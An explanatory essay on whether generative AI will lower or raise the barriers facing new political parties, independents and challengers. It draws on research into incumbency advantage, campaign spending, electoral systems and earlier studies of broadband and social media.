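# Will AI lower or raise the barriers to new political parties and challengers?

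## The costs a new party or challenger faces

New parties, independent candidates and challengers to sitting politicians all have to pay for a campaign, which requires staff, advertising, a way to reach voters and a place on the ballot. The sitting politician, or incumbent, has met many of these costs in earlier campaigns. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that newcomers must overcome but that established competitors have already met or escape.

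Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, can do some of the work that campaigns have paid people to do, so it could lower these barriers. But incumbents and large parties can use it too, and they have more money and data. Research on earlier technologies calls it equalisation when a technology narrows the gap between weak and strong competitors, and normalisation when the strong also adopt it and keep or widen their lead.

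### Who the newcomers are and what they need

A challenger is anyone who runs against an incumbent. In the United States, many do so in a primary, the vote that picks a party's candidate. A primary challenger who wins takes over the party's label, its line on the ballot and usually most of its voters. An independent runs without a party's nomination and has none of these advantages. A new party has to build a label from nothing and find candidates to run under it, often in many districts at once. Any of these newcomers is an insurgent if it runs without the support of an established party's leadership. A Democrat whom the national party recruits to unseat a Republican is a challenger but not an insurgent, because an established organisation backs the campaign.

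A new party or challenger must first obtain ballot access by meeting legal conditions, such as collecting signatures or paying a deposit. It then needs money, which comes from donors or, in the United States, indirectly from super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Money pays for an organisation, which even major-party candidates struggle to get. The Pipeline Fund, a group that supports progressive candidates, surveyed nearly 1,000 local Democratic hopefuls. According to Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns*, 49% said they had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed. Many wanted experienced staff and campaign managers.

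A campaign also needs a message. To choose one, well-funded campaigns run message tests, in which they show different messages to random groups of people and compare how their views change. A cheaper substitute is to question simulated voters, which are AI models told to answer as a given kind of voter would. Campaigns deliver the message through calls, visits, post and advertising, and decide whom to target using a voter file, a database of registered voters with their addresses, turnout history and estimated opinions. Recognition and trust are harder to buy because they build up over years, which an incumbent has already had.

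Some of these costs are fixed, meaning a campaign pays them once, however many voters it reaches. Phil Vangelakos of the Republican firm Push Digital Group told Campaigns & Elections that a traditional producer would charge $20,000 or $30,000 for a television production. That is a tiny share of a Senate campaign's budget, but it can use up the entire budget of a state legislative campaign.

Cheaper campaigning could lead many more newcomers to run without improving their chances of winning. In the 14 US states that had held state legislative primaries by May 2026, 43 incumbents had lost, according to Ballotpedia's *2.6% of state legislative incumbents have lost their primaries*. That was 2.6% of the incumbents who sought re-election, but 11.4% of those who had an opponent. Fewer than one in four incumbents had an opponent at all, and most of those who did still won.

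### The incumbency advantage

The incumbency advantage is the extra support a candidate gets from already holding the seat, compared with what another candidate of the same party would get there. Brown (2014) lists its usual sources. Incumbents can use the resources of office to advertise themselves and claim credit for what government does locally. Donors who want access would rather give to them than to a challenger who is unlikely to win, and the most capable rivals don't run against them.

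Political scientists call this last effect "scare-off". A state legislator who wants a seat in Congress must usually give up her current seat to run, so she waits until the incumbent retires or gets into trouble. Meanwhile, the incumbent faces a weaker challenger and wins easily, which discourages the next strong candidate.

Researchers disagree about how much of the incumbency advantage comes from scare-off. Influential studies from the 1990s attributed most of the growth in the advantage to it. Hall and Snyder (2013), in *How Much of the Incumbency Advantage is Due to Scare-Off?*, tested the idea on very close elections, where chance more or less decides which party gets the incumbent. If incumbency scares off good opponents, the party that narrowly lost should field a weaker candidate next time. But in US House races from 1948 to 2010, the share of the losing party's candidates who had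 previously held elective office was about 50% in both the close election and the next one. The party that had narrowly won still kept the seat three times in four. Hall and Snyder estimate that scare-off accounts for only 5–7% of the advantage.

*Challenger Quality and the Incumbency Advantage* (Ban, Llaudet and Snyder, 2014) gives a much higher figure, based on state senate elections in eleven states with term limits. Lower-house members forced out by term limits have no seat to lose by challenging a senator. From what happened when these members ran, the paper tentatively attributes 30–40% of the incumbency advantage to scare-off.

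The two estimates may not conflict. A seat that has just changed hands in a close race attracts ambitious politicians whoever holds it, and the state senate study also included safer seats. But both studies count challengers as strong only if they have held office. Neither measures how many people without political careers consider running and decide against it, though cheap campaign tools seem most likely to draw in these people.

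Meanwhile, the incumbency advantage in House races has shrunk. FairVote's *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy* (2024) puts it at 1.1 percentage points in 2024, down from about six in the 2000s. FairVote campaigns for proportional voting and has an interest in showing that House races are predictable, but others find the same trend. Gary Jacobson, in *It's Nothing Personal*, links the decline to growing party loyalty, with fewer voters now backing one party for president and the other for Congress.

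Incumbents are still hard to beat. In 2024, 372 of the 383 House members who sought re-election won, and 84% of all House races ended with a margin of ten points or more, according to IVN's *We Already Know Who Will Win 81% of US House Races*. Most incumbents are protected because their party dominates the district, and a challenger from the other party can do little about that with cheaper leaflets and videos. In a primary, both candidates belong to the same party, so this protection disappears, and name recognition and money should matter more.

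House incumbents may be at greater risk of losing than their re-election rate suggests. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024) uses a statistical model to show that the chance of defeating them has stayed roughly constant, and "remarkably high", for two-thirds of a century. ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026) reports that 37 House incumbents from the Republican caucus lost their seats in the November 2026 general election, while no Democratic incumbent lost to a Republican. Losses that one-sided look more like the result of a national swing than of 37 better-run campaigns. Another 11 incumbents lost in primaries. Excluding those who lost to a fellow incumbent after redistricting, that ties 2022 for the most since 2014, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

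### What campaign spending buys

Jacobson (1978), in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, found that spending by challengers had a much greater effect on the results of the 1972 and 1974 House and Senate races than spending by incumbents. One explanation is that challengers lose partly because few voters have heard of them, and spending buys them recognition. Surveys of which candidates voters could recall supported this explanation.

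In the raw data, incumbents do worse the more they spend. Jacobson (1990), in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections*, explains that incumbents spend more when they feel threatened. In the 38 House districts he examined for 1986, an incumbent typically spent about $245,000 plus 91 cents for each dollar the opponent spent.

Donors give to challengers who look likely to do well, so a well-funded challenger may have been a strong one all along. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno (1988), in *Salvation for the Spendthrift Incumbent*, tried to correct for this and for differences in the quality of challengers. They used incumbents' spending at the previous election to separate their usual level of spending from their response to a threatening race. The gap between the estimated effects of challenger and incumbent spending then almost closed. In their estimates for 1978, an extra $100,000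 was worth about 4.9 points of the vote to a challenger and 4.5 to an incumbent.

Jacobson reran their model on five elections between 1976 and 1986 and found that challengers' and incumbents' spending had nearly equal effects only in 1978. By 1986 the same sum, adjusted for inflation, gained a challenger 2.9 points and an incumbent 0.9. He also objected that the model treated an incumbent's millionth dollar as being as useful as the first. When he allowed for diminishing returns, even in 1978 challengers' spending had about twice the effect of incumbents'.

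He then used a survey that interviewed the same voters in September 1986 and again in the last two weeks of the campaign. He looked at which of the 3,808 people in districts where a challenger faced an incumbent had changed their minds. A challenger who spent nothing had about a 4% chance of winning over a voter who had not been a supporter in September, compared with 16% for one who spent $900,000. Big spenders also kept more of their existing supporters. Overall, challengers who spent less than $204,000 lost ground between the two interviews, while the biggest spenders gained about nine points. The average House challenger that year spent roughly $129,000, well below the amount needed to avoid losing ground.

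This is better evidence than a comparison of totals after election day, but it is not conclusive. The economist Steven Levitt pointed out that good candidates would attract both votes and money even if spending had no effect. A gifted challenger could therefore raise more money and gain more support in October without the spending causing the gain. The figures also come from a time when voters crossed party lines more readily than they do now.

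Still, the dispute affects who would benefit from AI. Suppose a new tool doubled what every campaign could do with a dollar. If Jacobson is right, challengers would gain more, because the incumbent's extra advertising would reach people who already know the incumbent. (He similarly thought legal caps on spending would mostly protect incumbents.) If Green and Krasno are closer to the truth, the side with more money would benefit at least as much.

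### Plurality and proportional systems

New parties also have to turn their votes into seats. In a plurality system, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat, while proportional representation gives parties seats roughly in line with their share of the vote. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger explained why plurality is much harder on new parties in *Factors in a Two-Party and Multiparty System* (1972).

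Part of the reason is what Duverger called a mechanical effect, which is that votes for losing candidates elect nobody. In the British election of 1964, the Liberals won 11.2% of the vote but only 1.4% of the seats, an eighth of their proportional share. The other part is psychological. Duverger imagined a district with 100,000 moderate voters and 80,000 communists. If the moderates split between two parties and the smaller takes more than 20,000 votes, the communist wins. To avoid that result, moderate voters desert the weaker of their two parties at the next election. A new party can therefore lose the votes of people who like it best.

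Duverger compared plurality voting to a brake on new parties. In his account, proportional representation simply registers new parties when they appear, although most countries that use it limit this effect, for instance by requiring a minimum share of the vote. He thought that social forces, not electoral rules, create parties, and that the rules speed up or slow down the process.

Gary Cox's *Electoral Rules and Electoral Coordination* generalizes the argument. In a district with M seats, the number of serious competitors tends to be no more than M + 1. When everyone has a fair idea of who will finish where, the first M − 1 seats are effectively settled, and the likely last winner and the likely first loser compete for the remaining one. That makes (M − 1) + 2, or M + 1, serious competitors. A single-seat district therefore has room for two serious candidates, and a ten-seat district for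 up to eleven.

Cox applies the M + 1 rule both to how many competitors enter and to how many attract votes. If more than M + 1 enter, voters tend to concentrate on M + 1 of them. Cheaper campaigning could plausibly push entry above that limit, since it lets people run who do not much care whether they win. The limit on how many attract votes would still hold, so the ballot would get longer without changing who wins.

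Both patterns require voters and candidates to care mostly about the current election and to have good information about who stands a chance. In Papua New Guinea, where nobody could tell in advance who the front-runners were, single-seat districts had almost 14 candidates on average in 1987. The rule also works district by district. India used plurality voting between 1957 and 1977 and had the equivalent of 2.6 parties in the average district but 4.2 nationally, on a measure that gives large parties more weight, because different parties were strong in different regions. A new party with a local stronghold can therefore survive under plurality, while one with the same support spread thinly across the country wins no seats.

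This also affects which kind of newcomer appears. According to Cox, a group is more likely to join an established party as a faction when that party's nominations are easy to enter and the share of votes needed for a seat is high. The United States has open primaries in many states and plurality elections almost everywhere, so its insurgents have good reason to run inside the two big parties.

### A worked example

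In a hypothetical race, a challenger has $200,000 and an incumbent has $1 million. Each pays $150,000 in fixed costs and spends the rest on contacting voters, at $1,000 per unit of contact. The challenger can afford 50 units and the incumbent 850, so 5.6% of the contact voters receive comes from the challenger.

| Case | Challenger's contacts | Incumbent's contacts | Challenger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
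| Before AI | 50 | 850 | 5.6% |
| AI cuts the fixed cost to 30 | 170 | 970 | 14.9% |
| Fixed cost 30, and contact at half price for both | 340 | 1,940 | 14.9% |
| Fixed cost 30, and each incumbent contact counts 1.5 times | 170 | 1,455 | 10.5% |
| Ballot access costs the challenger 100, before AI | cannot run | 850 | none |
| Ballot access costs the challenger 100, fixed cost 30 | 70 | 970 | 6.7% |

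Cutting the fixed cost saves each side 120, which is 60% of the challenger's budget but 12% of the incumbent's, so the challenger's share of contacts nearly triples. Even if the fixed cost fell to zero, that share would rise only to 16.7% (200 of 1,200 contacts), which is the challenger's share of the money.

Halving the price of contact leaves the challenger's share of contacts unchanged because both sides get twice as many, but the incumbent's lead grows from 800 contacts to 1,600. In the fourth case, the incumbent has better data, which helps AI pick the right voters and messages and reduces the challenger's gain by almost half. In the last two cases, only the challenger must pay 100 to get on the ballot. The challenger is 50 short and cannot run before AI, but can run afterwards, with a share of contacts barely larger than in the first row.

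The example assumes that a contact from an unknown challenger is worth the same as one from a familiar incumbent. If Jacobson is right, this understates what the challenger gains. It also keeps both budgets fixed, although donors may give more to a challenger who suddenly looks credible, and incumbents spend more when challengers do. It includes only one challenger, but lower costs might bring in several, who would split the vote against the incumbent. Finally, it assumes that voters give the two-thousandth message as much attention as the first, and that AI does the work as well as the people it replaces.

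A newcomer's share of contacts with voters is not the same as its share of the vote, because most voters already favor a party. How many seats those votes win also depends on the electoral rules. A newcomer who rose from 5.6% to 14.9% of the vote would normally still win nothing in a plurality district, but would usually gain a seat in a ten-seat proportional district.

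## Three positions on what AI will do

People who run campaigns and people who study them mostly agree that AI makes campaign work cheaper, but they disagree about how this will affect who wins. Some expect AI to let newcomers compete with far richer opponents. Others expect established parties and incumbents to benefit more, because they have the money and data to use AI on a large scale. Sceptics expect little change in election results, because they think cost was never the main obstacle.

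### AI lowers the barriers

In March 2026 the American political organiser Mark Meckler predicted "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries". Meckler is president of Convention of States Action, a conservative group that wants the states to call a convention to amend the US Constitution. In an interview for Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*, he said a candidate can use AI to produce a network-quality commercial in a couple of hours, as good as one from an opponent with $50 million in the bank. He said AI can then place the commercial on social media, monitor how people respond and adjust the placements, at a tiny fraction of the traditional cost. Meckler also expects candidates to stop needing consultants, who he says generally take 15% for placing advertising.

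His prediction covers only primaries. He did not say how many wins would make a wave, or how much money counts as big funding, so people could read the same results as confirming or refuting it.

LaChapelle and Tucker (2023) had made a version of this argument some years earlier in *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Rich campaigns could pay large digital teams to write one ad for parents worried about schools and another for young people voting for the first time, and smaller campaigns could not compete. Now a small team can use cheap, no-code software to rewrite its messages for different groups hundreds of times a day. LaChapelle and Tucker expected this to help campaigns with few resources compete with richer ones.

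They also saw a danger for these campaigns, which may not have enough staff to check everything the software writes. When they asked ChatGPT to write an ad for a fictional candidate, the ad promised local jobs and lower prescription drug costs, neither of which was in the prompt. AI models have improved a great deal since 2023, but candidates are still responsible for what their campaigns publish.

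Smaller campaigns have also rarely been able to afford data scientists, according to Roll Call's *AI could sway the 2024 elections, campaign pros say* (2023). David Nickerson, a political scientist at Temple University, says that analysis that used to take a day now takes an hour or even minutes. A handful of people can therefore do work that required dozens two years earlier, he told the New York Times columnist Thomas Edsall, whom AlterNet's *Political operatives are weaponizing a new tool that could reshape elections forever* quotes. If Nickerson is right, a campaign's staff size should matter less.

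Barkhuff, in *There's An Opportunity Here*, makes a similar point about opposition research, the search for weaknesses in a candidate's record. Software can do in minutes what once took many junior associates, and candidates can use it to check their own records before they announce. That could be especially useful to a first-time candidate whom no party has vetted.

Eric Wilson, who runs the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, focuses on down-ballot races, such as those for state legislatures and school boards. He told Campaigns & Elections that AI would make these campaigns more professional by making consultants' services more accessible to them. Phil Vangelakos of Push Digital Group says his firm already accepts clients it would once have turned down, because a single employee can now produce an ad in a few hours. Meckler calls the consulting class a "cancer" and expects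 AI to make it unnecessary, but Wilson expects it to find more customers because newcomers will still pay for professional help, though less than before.

Small campaigns may also be quicker to experiment. The University of Texas at Austin's Center for Media Engagement found that local campaigns were more likely than national ones to use generative AI, largely because bigger campaigns are more afraid of failure. But it warned that many small campaigns lack the money and know-how to take full advantage of it.

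GoodParty.org, an organisation that wants to end the dominance of the two big US parties, argues that AI helps independents. Writing on its behalf in *AI in Politics*, Girardin (2025) says that sophisticated voter targeting used to be a luxury for major-party and well-funded campaigns, but that AI can now predict who is likely to vote and who might change their mind, without an expensive data consultant. Girardin adds that AI can take over routine work such as tracking donors and scheduling events, which leaves more money and time for meeting voters face to face, something AI cannot do. In New York, Zohran Mamdani used AI chatbots to organise volunteers and attract social media influencers while the party establishment opposed him, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. He became mayor, but that does not show how much the chatbots helped.

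The boldest version comes from Kenya, in Nation.Africa's *How AI has handed Gen Z the keys to political power*. Nelson Amenya, a strategy consultant and whistleblower, writes that the British firm Cambridge Analytica charged the ruling party an estimated 600 million shillings for its 2017 campaign, and argues that a student with a smartphone can now get tools as good as the ones the firm sold. He also argues that because TikTok picks videos for people according to how viewers behave, a young candidate who understands the platform could reach millions without buying advertising. Older politicians can hire someone to make videos for them, but he thinks young voters will notice. He accepts that viral moments do not win elections and that a movement still has to organise ward by ward.

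Many of the people who make this case have something to sell. Vangelakos's firm sells advertising services, and GoodParty.org promotes its own campaign tools. Robert Tatterson, who wrote *Embrace AI* for Campaigns & Elections, heads a company that offers AI replicas of voters for testing messages. In an Atlantic article excerpted by Election Law Blog, Russell Berman described a generation of tech entrepreneurs who make the same pitch, that AI could make running for office much cheaper within a few years, something decades of campaign-finance reform had failed to do. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, but they also know better than most what campaigns used to pay.

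### Established competitors gain more

The opposing argument is that the tools are cheap but everyone will have them. Joe Trippi, who managed Howard Dean's 2004 presidential campaign, told Edsall in *Political Campaigns Have No Idea What's About to Hit Them* (2026) that no campaign or party will pass up AI's power to manipulate. Political Wire's *Campaigns Go All-In on AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 New York Times report that Republican and Democratic campaigns once wary of AI were rushing to adopt it. Campaigns that held back could fall far behind.

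If every campaign has the same AI tool, it gives none of them an edge. The advantage then goes to the campaigns with more of the resources that make it useful, such as advertising, good data and skilled staff. Those resources stay expensive, so they matter more when AI makes another part of the campaign cheap.

Message testing is a good example. Nathaniel Lubin and his co-authors analysed 146 advertising experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), they found that persuasive ads are hard to predict and that experiments help campaigns identify them. But most of the benefit goes to campaigns that can afford to run the best ads on a large scale, so experiments can increase the influence of money.

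Suppose a campaign's usual ad wins over two of every 1,000 people who see it, and a test reveals another that wins over three. A rich campaign that can show the better ad to two million people gains 2,000 extra votes, while a campaign that can reach only 50,000 gains 50. Even if AI made the test free for both, the rich campaign would gain 40 times as much from it.

Showing ads to people still costs a lot. By mid-October, campaigns and political groups had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 US elections, most of them from the Republican side (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). If AI makes an ad almost free to produce, most of that money must have gone toward getting people to see it.

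Newcomers also lack data. Commercial organisations build voter databases and rent them to promising candidates, according to The Flaw's *The Cost of Elections*. One of the best-known suppliers, NGP VAN, grew out of two companies with deep Democratic connections. Some of the new AI firms have similar ties. Quiller, whose software drafts fundraising emails and volunteer scripts, works with Democratic candidates and organisations that share its values, according to Hilary Lehr, who runs the company. An independent may therefore be unable to buy some of the best tools. A Democrat challenging a Democratic incumbent could face the same problem if suppliers do not want to offend the party.

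Lehr was speaking at a Harvard panel described in the Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot*. The moderator, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, asked whether the panelists' products made politics more democratic or increased the difference in power. Jordan Berger, co-founder of DonorAtlas, acknowledged that his company's donor-research software most helps people who are already good at raising money. "We make the best better," he said. DonorAtlas has built 20 million detailed donor profiles, but somebody still has to call those donors and persuade them to give.

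David Lazer, a political scientist at Northeastern University, told Edsall to think of AI as doubling or tripling the labor force of consultants, or much more, according to AlterNet. He expects campaigns to still need serious human expertise. He did not say which campaigns would benefit most, but doubling helps a campaign with twenty experts more than a campaign with one. Nickerson, by contrast, describes a small team catching up because there is only so much analysis to do.

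AI could also weaken an advantage that some insurgents have. An enthusiastic movement can find volunteers to call voters, while a rich candidate who excites nobody has to pay for callers. An article in The Nation (2024) described AI callers that can hold a natural-sounding conversation and make thousands of calls without a break. It suggested they could help underdogs such as Shamaine Daniels, who was running for Congress in Pennsylvania, but warned that a wealthy candidate without real supporters could buy such callers in bulk.

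That example also shows a gap in the argument, because the advantage it describes comes more from having money than from being established. A billionaire running as an independent has no party behind them but can pay for data, tests and airtime. If AI makes spending more effective, it may help a few very rich newcomers as well as incumbents and big parties, but do little for everyone else.

Andreas Jungherr, a German political scientist, gave another reason in 2023 to expect AI to protect the status quo. AI systems learn typical patterns from past data, so when they summarise or sort political opinions, they favour common positions. The views of outsiders and minorities can disappear unless somebody corrects for this, and new parties often start with such views.

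### AI changes little

Those who expect little change point to obstacles that would remain however cheap campaigning becomes. Plurality voting would still deny seats to most new parties with thinly spread support. Party loyalty is another obstacle, though it matters much less in primaries, where Meckler expects his wave. Ballot-access laws that require thousands of signatures from real voters would still require the same number, whatever software a candidate uses.

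The scholars who have applied this scepticism to AI mostly study persuasion and political communication, and they mainly argue that campaigns struggle to change people's minds. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman tell campaigns not to expect overwhelming effects from any effort to register, turn out or persuade voters. They wrote about tactics used before generative AI, so their evidence does not rule out that a new tactic will work better.

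Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, and his colleagues ran experiments in which people talked with an AI model about candidates. These conversations changed preferences more than video ads typically do, but Berinsky doubts that this will decide elections. He told Edsall that people had predicted revolutions from television, direct mail, cable news, social media and microtargeting, and that each turned out "smaller than advertised", because voters are harder to move than observers assume.

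He also pointed to what he called the delivery problem. Researchers can arrange for people to talk with an AI model about an election, but a campaign has to find voters willing to do that, and the most willing may be those who have already decided how to vote. According to Berinsky, nobody had solved this problem by April 2026. It might be harder for an unknown challenger than for a famous incumbent, since people are less likely to start a conversation about someone they haven't heard of.

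*Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from the 2024 elections. It mainly responds to fears that AI would manipulate voters, but its reasons apply equally to hopes that AI will help candidates with little money. The paper argues that campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, that AI-driven microtargeting has had limited effects, and that voters' social and personal circumstances matter more than AI-generated content.

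Jungherr expects little change in the balance of power for a different reason. He argues that individual votes are hard to predict because people vote rarely and modelers mostly can't see whom they chose. Campaigns can better predict who will turn out or donate, which could give one of them an edge. But he thinks any edge is likely to be brief, and doubts it could become a systematic shift of power, because AI tools are widely available and campaigns learn from each other's successes and failures.

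If that is right, a newcomer who is first to use a tool well might win one election with it, but opponents would have the same tool by the next. The argument is less convincing where campaigns need private data or a large budget to copy each other, since people who expect established competitors to gain point to those same resources. Jungherr also notes that researchers have debunked Cambridge Analytica's claims about its power over voters, so although Amenya's student may well have tools as good as the company's, those tools may never have been worth 600 million shillings.

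The Brennan Center had become more cautious by 2025. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) attribute the idea that AI would level the playing field to "self-labeled techno-optimists". They write that it would be a stretch to say AI had transformed the 2024 US elections, for good or ill. But they think this was partly because the technology was so new, and they expect campaigns to use it much more in the following years.

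Finally, sceptics can argue that voters want a human touch from politicians. Nickerson expects AI to replace people throughout the campaign industry, but also says that only people can inspire voters and build trust, and that campaigns need social networks to win over local opinion leaders. A challenger who saves money on ads could hire more organisers to do this work, but AI would not do it for them.

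### Sanders and Schneier's conditional view

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who have written often about AI in politics, do not fit into any of these camps. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* calls AI a "force multiplier" that campaigners, organisers, citizens and governments can all use for very different purposes. The net result depends on how these uses interact, and the essay concludes that nobody can know it in advance. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, compare AI to a fire that political actors can harness rather than a natural disaster that happens to them.

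On this view, it matters a great deal who adopts the technology. In October 2025, Sanders and Schneier expected one side to do most of the AI campaigning in the 2026 elections, and they thought Republicans were better placed. That could give one party a systematic advantage if the tools worked even partly as promised. Walker's advertising figures fit this forecast, since most of the AI-generated ads were Republican. But the New York Times found both parties rushing to adopt AI by June, and recognisably AI-generated ads are only the most visible use of it. Campaigns can also use AI for research or fundraising without outsiders noticing.

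Sanders and Schneier also expect AI to make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats. These challengers have little money, so they benefit from cheap help, and they can also use AI to get attention. Jason Palmer, a little-known rival to Joe Biden in 2024, made heavy use of AI avatars and won the Democratic primary in American Samoa, a small US territory. Two long-shot challengers to the congressman Don Beyer debated an AI version of him after he declined to appear. Stunts like these worked partly because they were new. Sanders and Schneier expected that by 2026 voters would have seen so much AI-generated content from the White House that it would no longer surprise them.

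The other condition is what candidates use AI for. In *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) compare AI to social media in 2008, when Barack Obama's campaign used Facebook to get supporters to recruit their own friends, which political scientists call relational organizing. Most candidates had used AI for much less ambitious things, such as writing more fundraising emails or making avatars of themselves, which still broadcast one candidate's message to many voters.

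A more ambitious campaign might ask a supporter to have an AI assistant write to a hundred friends, tailoring each message to their past conversations. Persuasion still has to pass from one person to another because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, if one person's AI assistant merely persuades another's, no human notices and no vote changes. Candidates could also use AI to collect the views of thousands of voters and revise their platforms in response. In November 2025, Schneier and Sanders thought the new Japanese party Team Mirai had come closest to this, and that no American candidate had yet done it.

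If they are right, a newcomer who uses AI only to make cheaper ads will gain little, because opponents can do the same. A newcomer who builds a different kind of organisation could gain more, since an established party may find it harder to change how it works than to buy software. They think AI gives anyone who runs for office the means to try what Obama did, though they don't think it can make up for a dull candidate.

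A group led by Archon Fung and Bailey Flanigan at Harvard argues that AI's effect on democracy will depend less on the technology than on how leaders and institutions use and regulate it, according to the Ash Center. For new parties and challengers, the relevant institutions include those that write the rules on ballots and campaign money, and the politicians in them are mostly incumbents.

### The questions that divide them

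Evidence could settle much of this disagreement, because the positions lead to different answers to these questions:

- Did broadband and social media help weak parties and candidates more than strong ones?
- Could parties that organised cheaply online, such as Italy's Five Star Movement and the Pirate parties, turn early success into lasting power?
- Can AI produce and test messages well enough to replace the staff and experiments that rich campaigns pay for?
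- Do conversations with AI change votes in real campaigns, and can an unknown candidate get voters to take part in them?
- Does AI help newcomers raise money, or does it mostly help those who already have donors?
- How much of a newcomer's difficulty comes from ballot-access rules, and can AI make them any easier to meet?
- Do chatbots and social media platforms bring lesser-known candidates to voters' attention or leave them out?
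- Did AI help Team Mirai win seats, or did it succeed for other reasons?
- Did more challengers and independents run in the US elections of 2026, and did more of them win?

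## What studies of broadband and social media found

Broadband and social media made it much cheaper to reach voters. This helped new candidates raise a little more money, and many candidates who could never have afforded television began to advertise. There is much less evidence that it helped newcomers win more elections.

### What the two hypotheses predict

The case for equalisation began with cost. A basic website costs small and large parties about the same, and voters can open either party's site with a click. By contrast, television time goes to whoever can pay for it, and editors decide which candidates appear in newspapers. Weak competitors had the least access to these older media, so they should have gained the most from the internet.

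In *Politics as Usual* (2000), Michael Margolis and David Resnick argued for normalisation, expecting the parties and interests that dominated politics offline to dominate it online too. A large party can pay for a better website, staff to keep it current and advertising to bring people to it. Publishing something is also easier than finding an audience. Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020) note in *Social Media and Political Contributions* that Barack Obama had more than 100 million Twitter followers in 2018, while Paul Cook, a sitting member of the House, had about 14,000.

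Early results can fit both hypotheses, because weak competitors have more reason to experiment and so may adopt a technology first and gain from it for an election or two. That gain should last after everyone else has adopted the technology if equalisation is right, but disappear once large parties hire people to do the same thing better if normalisation is right.

### Twitter and donations to new politicians

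Some of the best evidence for equalisation concerns donations. Petrova, Sen and Yildirim studied 1,834 politicians who ran for Congress and opened personal Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014. They compared donations before and after each politician joined, then compared the change between states with high and low Twitter use. They needed the second comparison because a candidate might join Twitter in the same week as starting to campaign in earnest, which could also raise donations. Joining should do little for a candidate in a state where hardly anyone uses Twitter, such as Wyoming or Montana at the time. If donations rise more where many people use it, Twitter is probably the reason.

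Petrova and colleagues looked mainly at donations under $1,000, since people who give more may be trying to buy influence. They compared a state with fairly heavy Twitter use (the 75th percentile) to one with fairly light use (the 25th). For politicians who had never been elected to Congress, joining Twitter raised weekly donations in the first month by 4.7% more in the heavy-use state in 2009. By 2014, when Americans used Twitter much more, the difference was 41%. They found no significant effect for politicians who had already won a seat in Congress.

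The sums were small, however. Candidates received an average of $1,534 a week in small donations around the time they joined. Over a whole campaign, the estimated gain for a new House candidate was 1% of all the money raised if the effect stopped after eight weeks, and 3.1% if it lasted until election day. A new candidate who would otherwise have raised $250,000 would get an extra $2,500 to $7,750. These figures measure only the difference between the two kinds of state, so the full effect of joining Twitter could be larger.

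*Social Media and Political Donations*, an earlier draft of the paper, estimated the gain for all candidates at 2–3% or more per campaign. The published estimate is lower, at 0.7–2%.

The extra money seems to have come from people discovering the candidate. First-time donors gave more after a politician joined Twitter, but repeat donors did not. House candidates gained, while Senate candidates, who tend to be better known, showed no clear gain. Politicians who were already on Facebook also showed no clear gain, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. These results fit Jacobson's view that challengers gain more from spending because they start out unknown.

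Petrova and colleagues also checked whether candidates campaigned harder in other ways when they joined Twitter. Campaign spending, television advertising and news coverage did not rise more in states with heavy Twitter use. The researchers had no separate data on digital advertising, but argue that a large increase would probably have shown up in the spending reports.

The main limitation is that "new" candidates include both state senators recruited by the national party and insurgents with no backing. The study therefore shows that Twitter helped people who had never served in Congress, but not that it helped outsiders more than candidates with party support.

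### Who advertises on Facebook

Facebook changed who could afford to advertise. A local television ad reaches a whole media market, which may contain dozens of state legislative districts, so most people who see a legislative candidate's ad can't vote for that candidate. Facebook sells ads in much smaller amounts and lets campaigns choose a much narrower area.

In the 2018 US elections, 7,298 candidates for Congress, statewide offices and state legislatures advertised on Facebook or television. Of these, 6,024 used only Facebook, 242 only television and 1,032 both. About 40% of state legislative candidates advertised on Facebook, while fewer than 10% advertised on television. In these races, challengers were more likely than incumbents to advertise on Facebook.

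This equalised access to advertising, but not the amount of it. In 2018 candidates spent about ten times as much on television as on Facebook, and for most campaigns for governor or the US Senate the gap was between $100,000 and $1 million. Challengers in these bigger races still could not run as many ads as incumbents. Rich campaigns also moved online. In 2020 the Trump and Biden campaigns and their allied super PACs spent an estimated $435 million on digital ads, about a quarter of their ad spending, according to *Digital Advertising in the 2022 Midterms*.

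Compared with the same candidate's television ads, Facebook ads attacked the opponent less, were more openly partisan and were about ten percentage points less likely to mention a policy issue. This suggests that candidates used Facebook more to mobilise existing supporters than to win over new ones. Campaigns can give Facebook a list of past donors and volunteers and show ads to those people. An incumbent has usually spent years building such a list, while a new party may barely have one.

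### Broadband, mobile internet and votes

Votes are harder to study, because places that get the internet first tend to be richer and more urban, and such places vote differently anyway. Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) got around this in *Politics 2.0*, using data on Italian municipalities from 1996 to 2013. Telephone companies supplied broadband over existing phone lines, and the cost depended on a town's position in the old voice network. Engineers had designed that network for phone calls, so a town's position in it should have had little to do with its later politics. The researchers could therefore compare towns that were cheap to connect with towns that were expensive.

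Until 2008, broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections. But it also helped people take part in politics in other ways, including through local protest groups that formed online. After 2008 the effect on turnout reversed, as those groups came together in a new party, the Five Star Movement.

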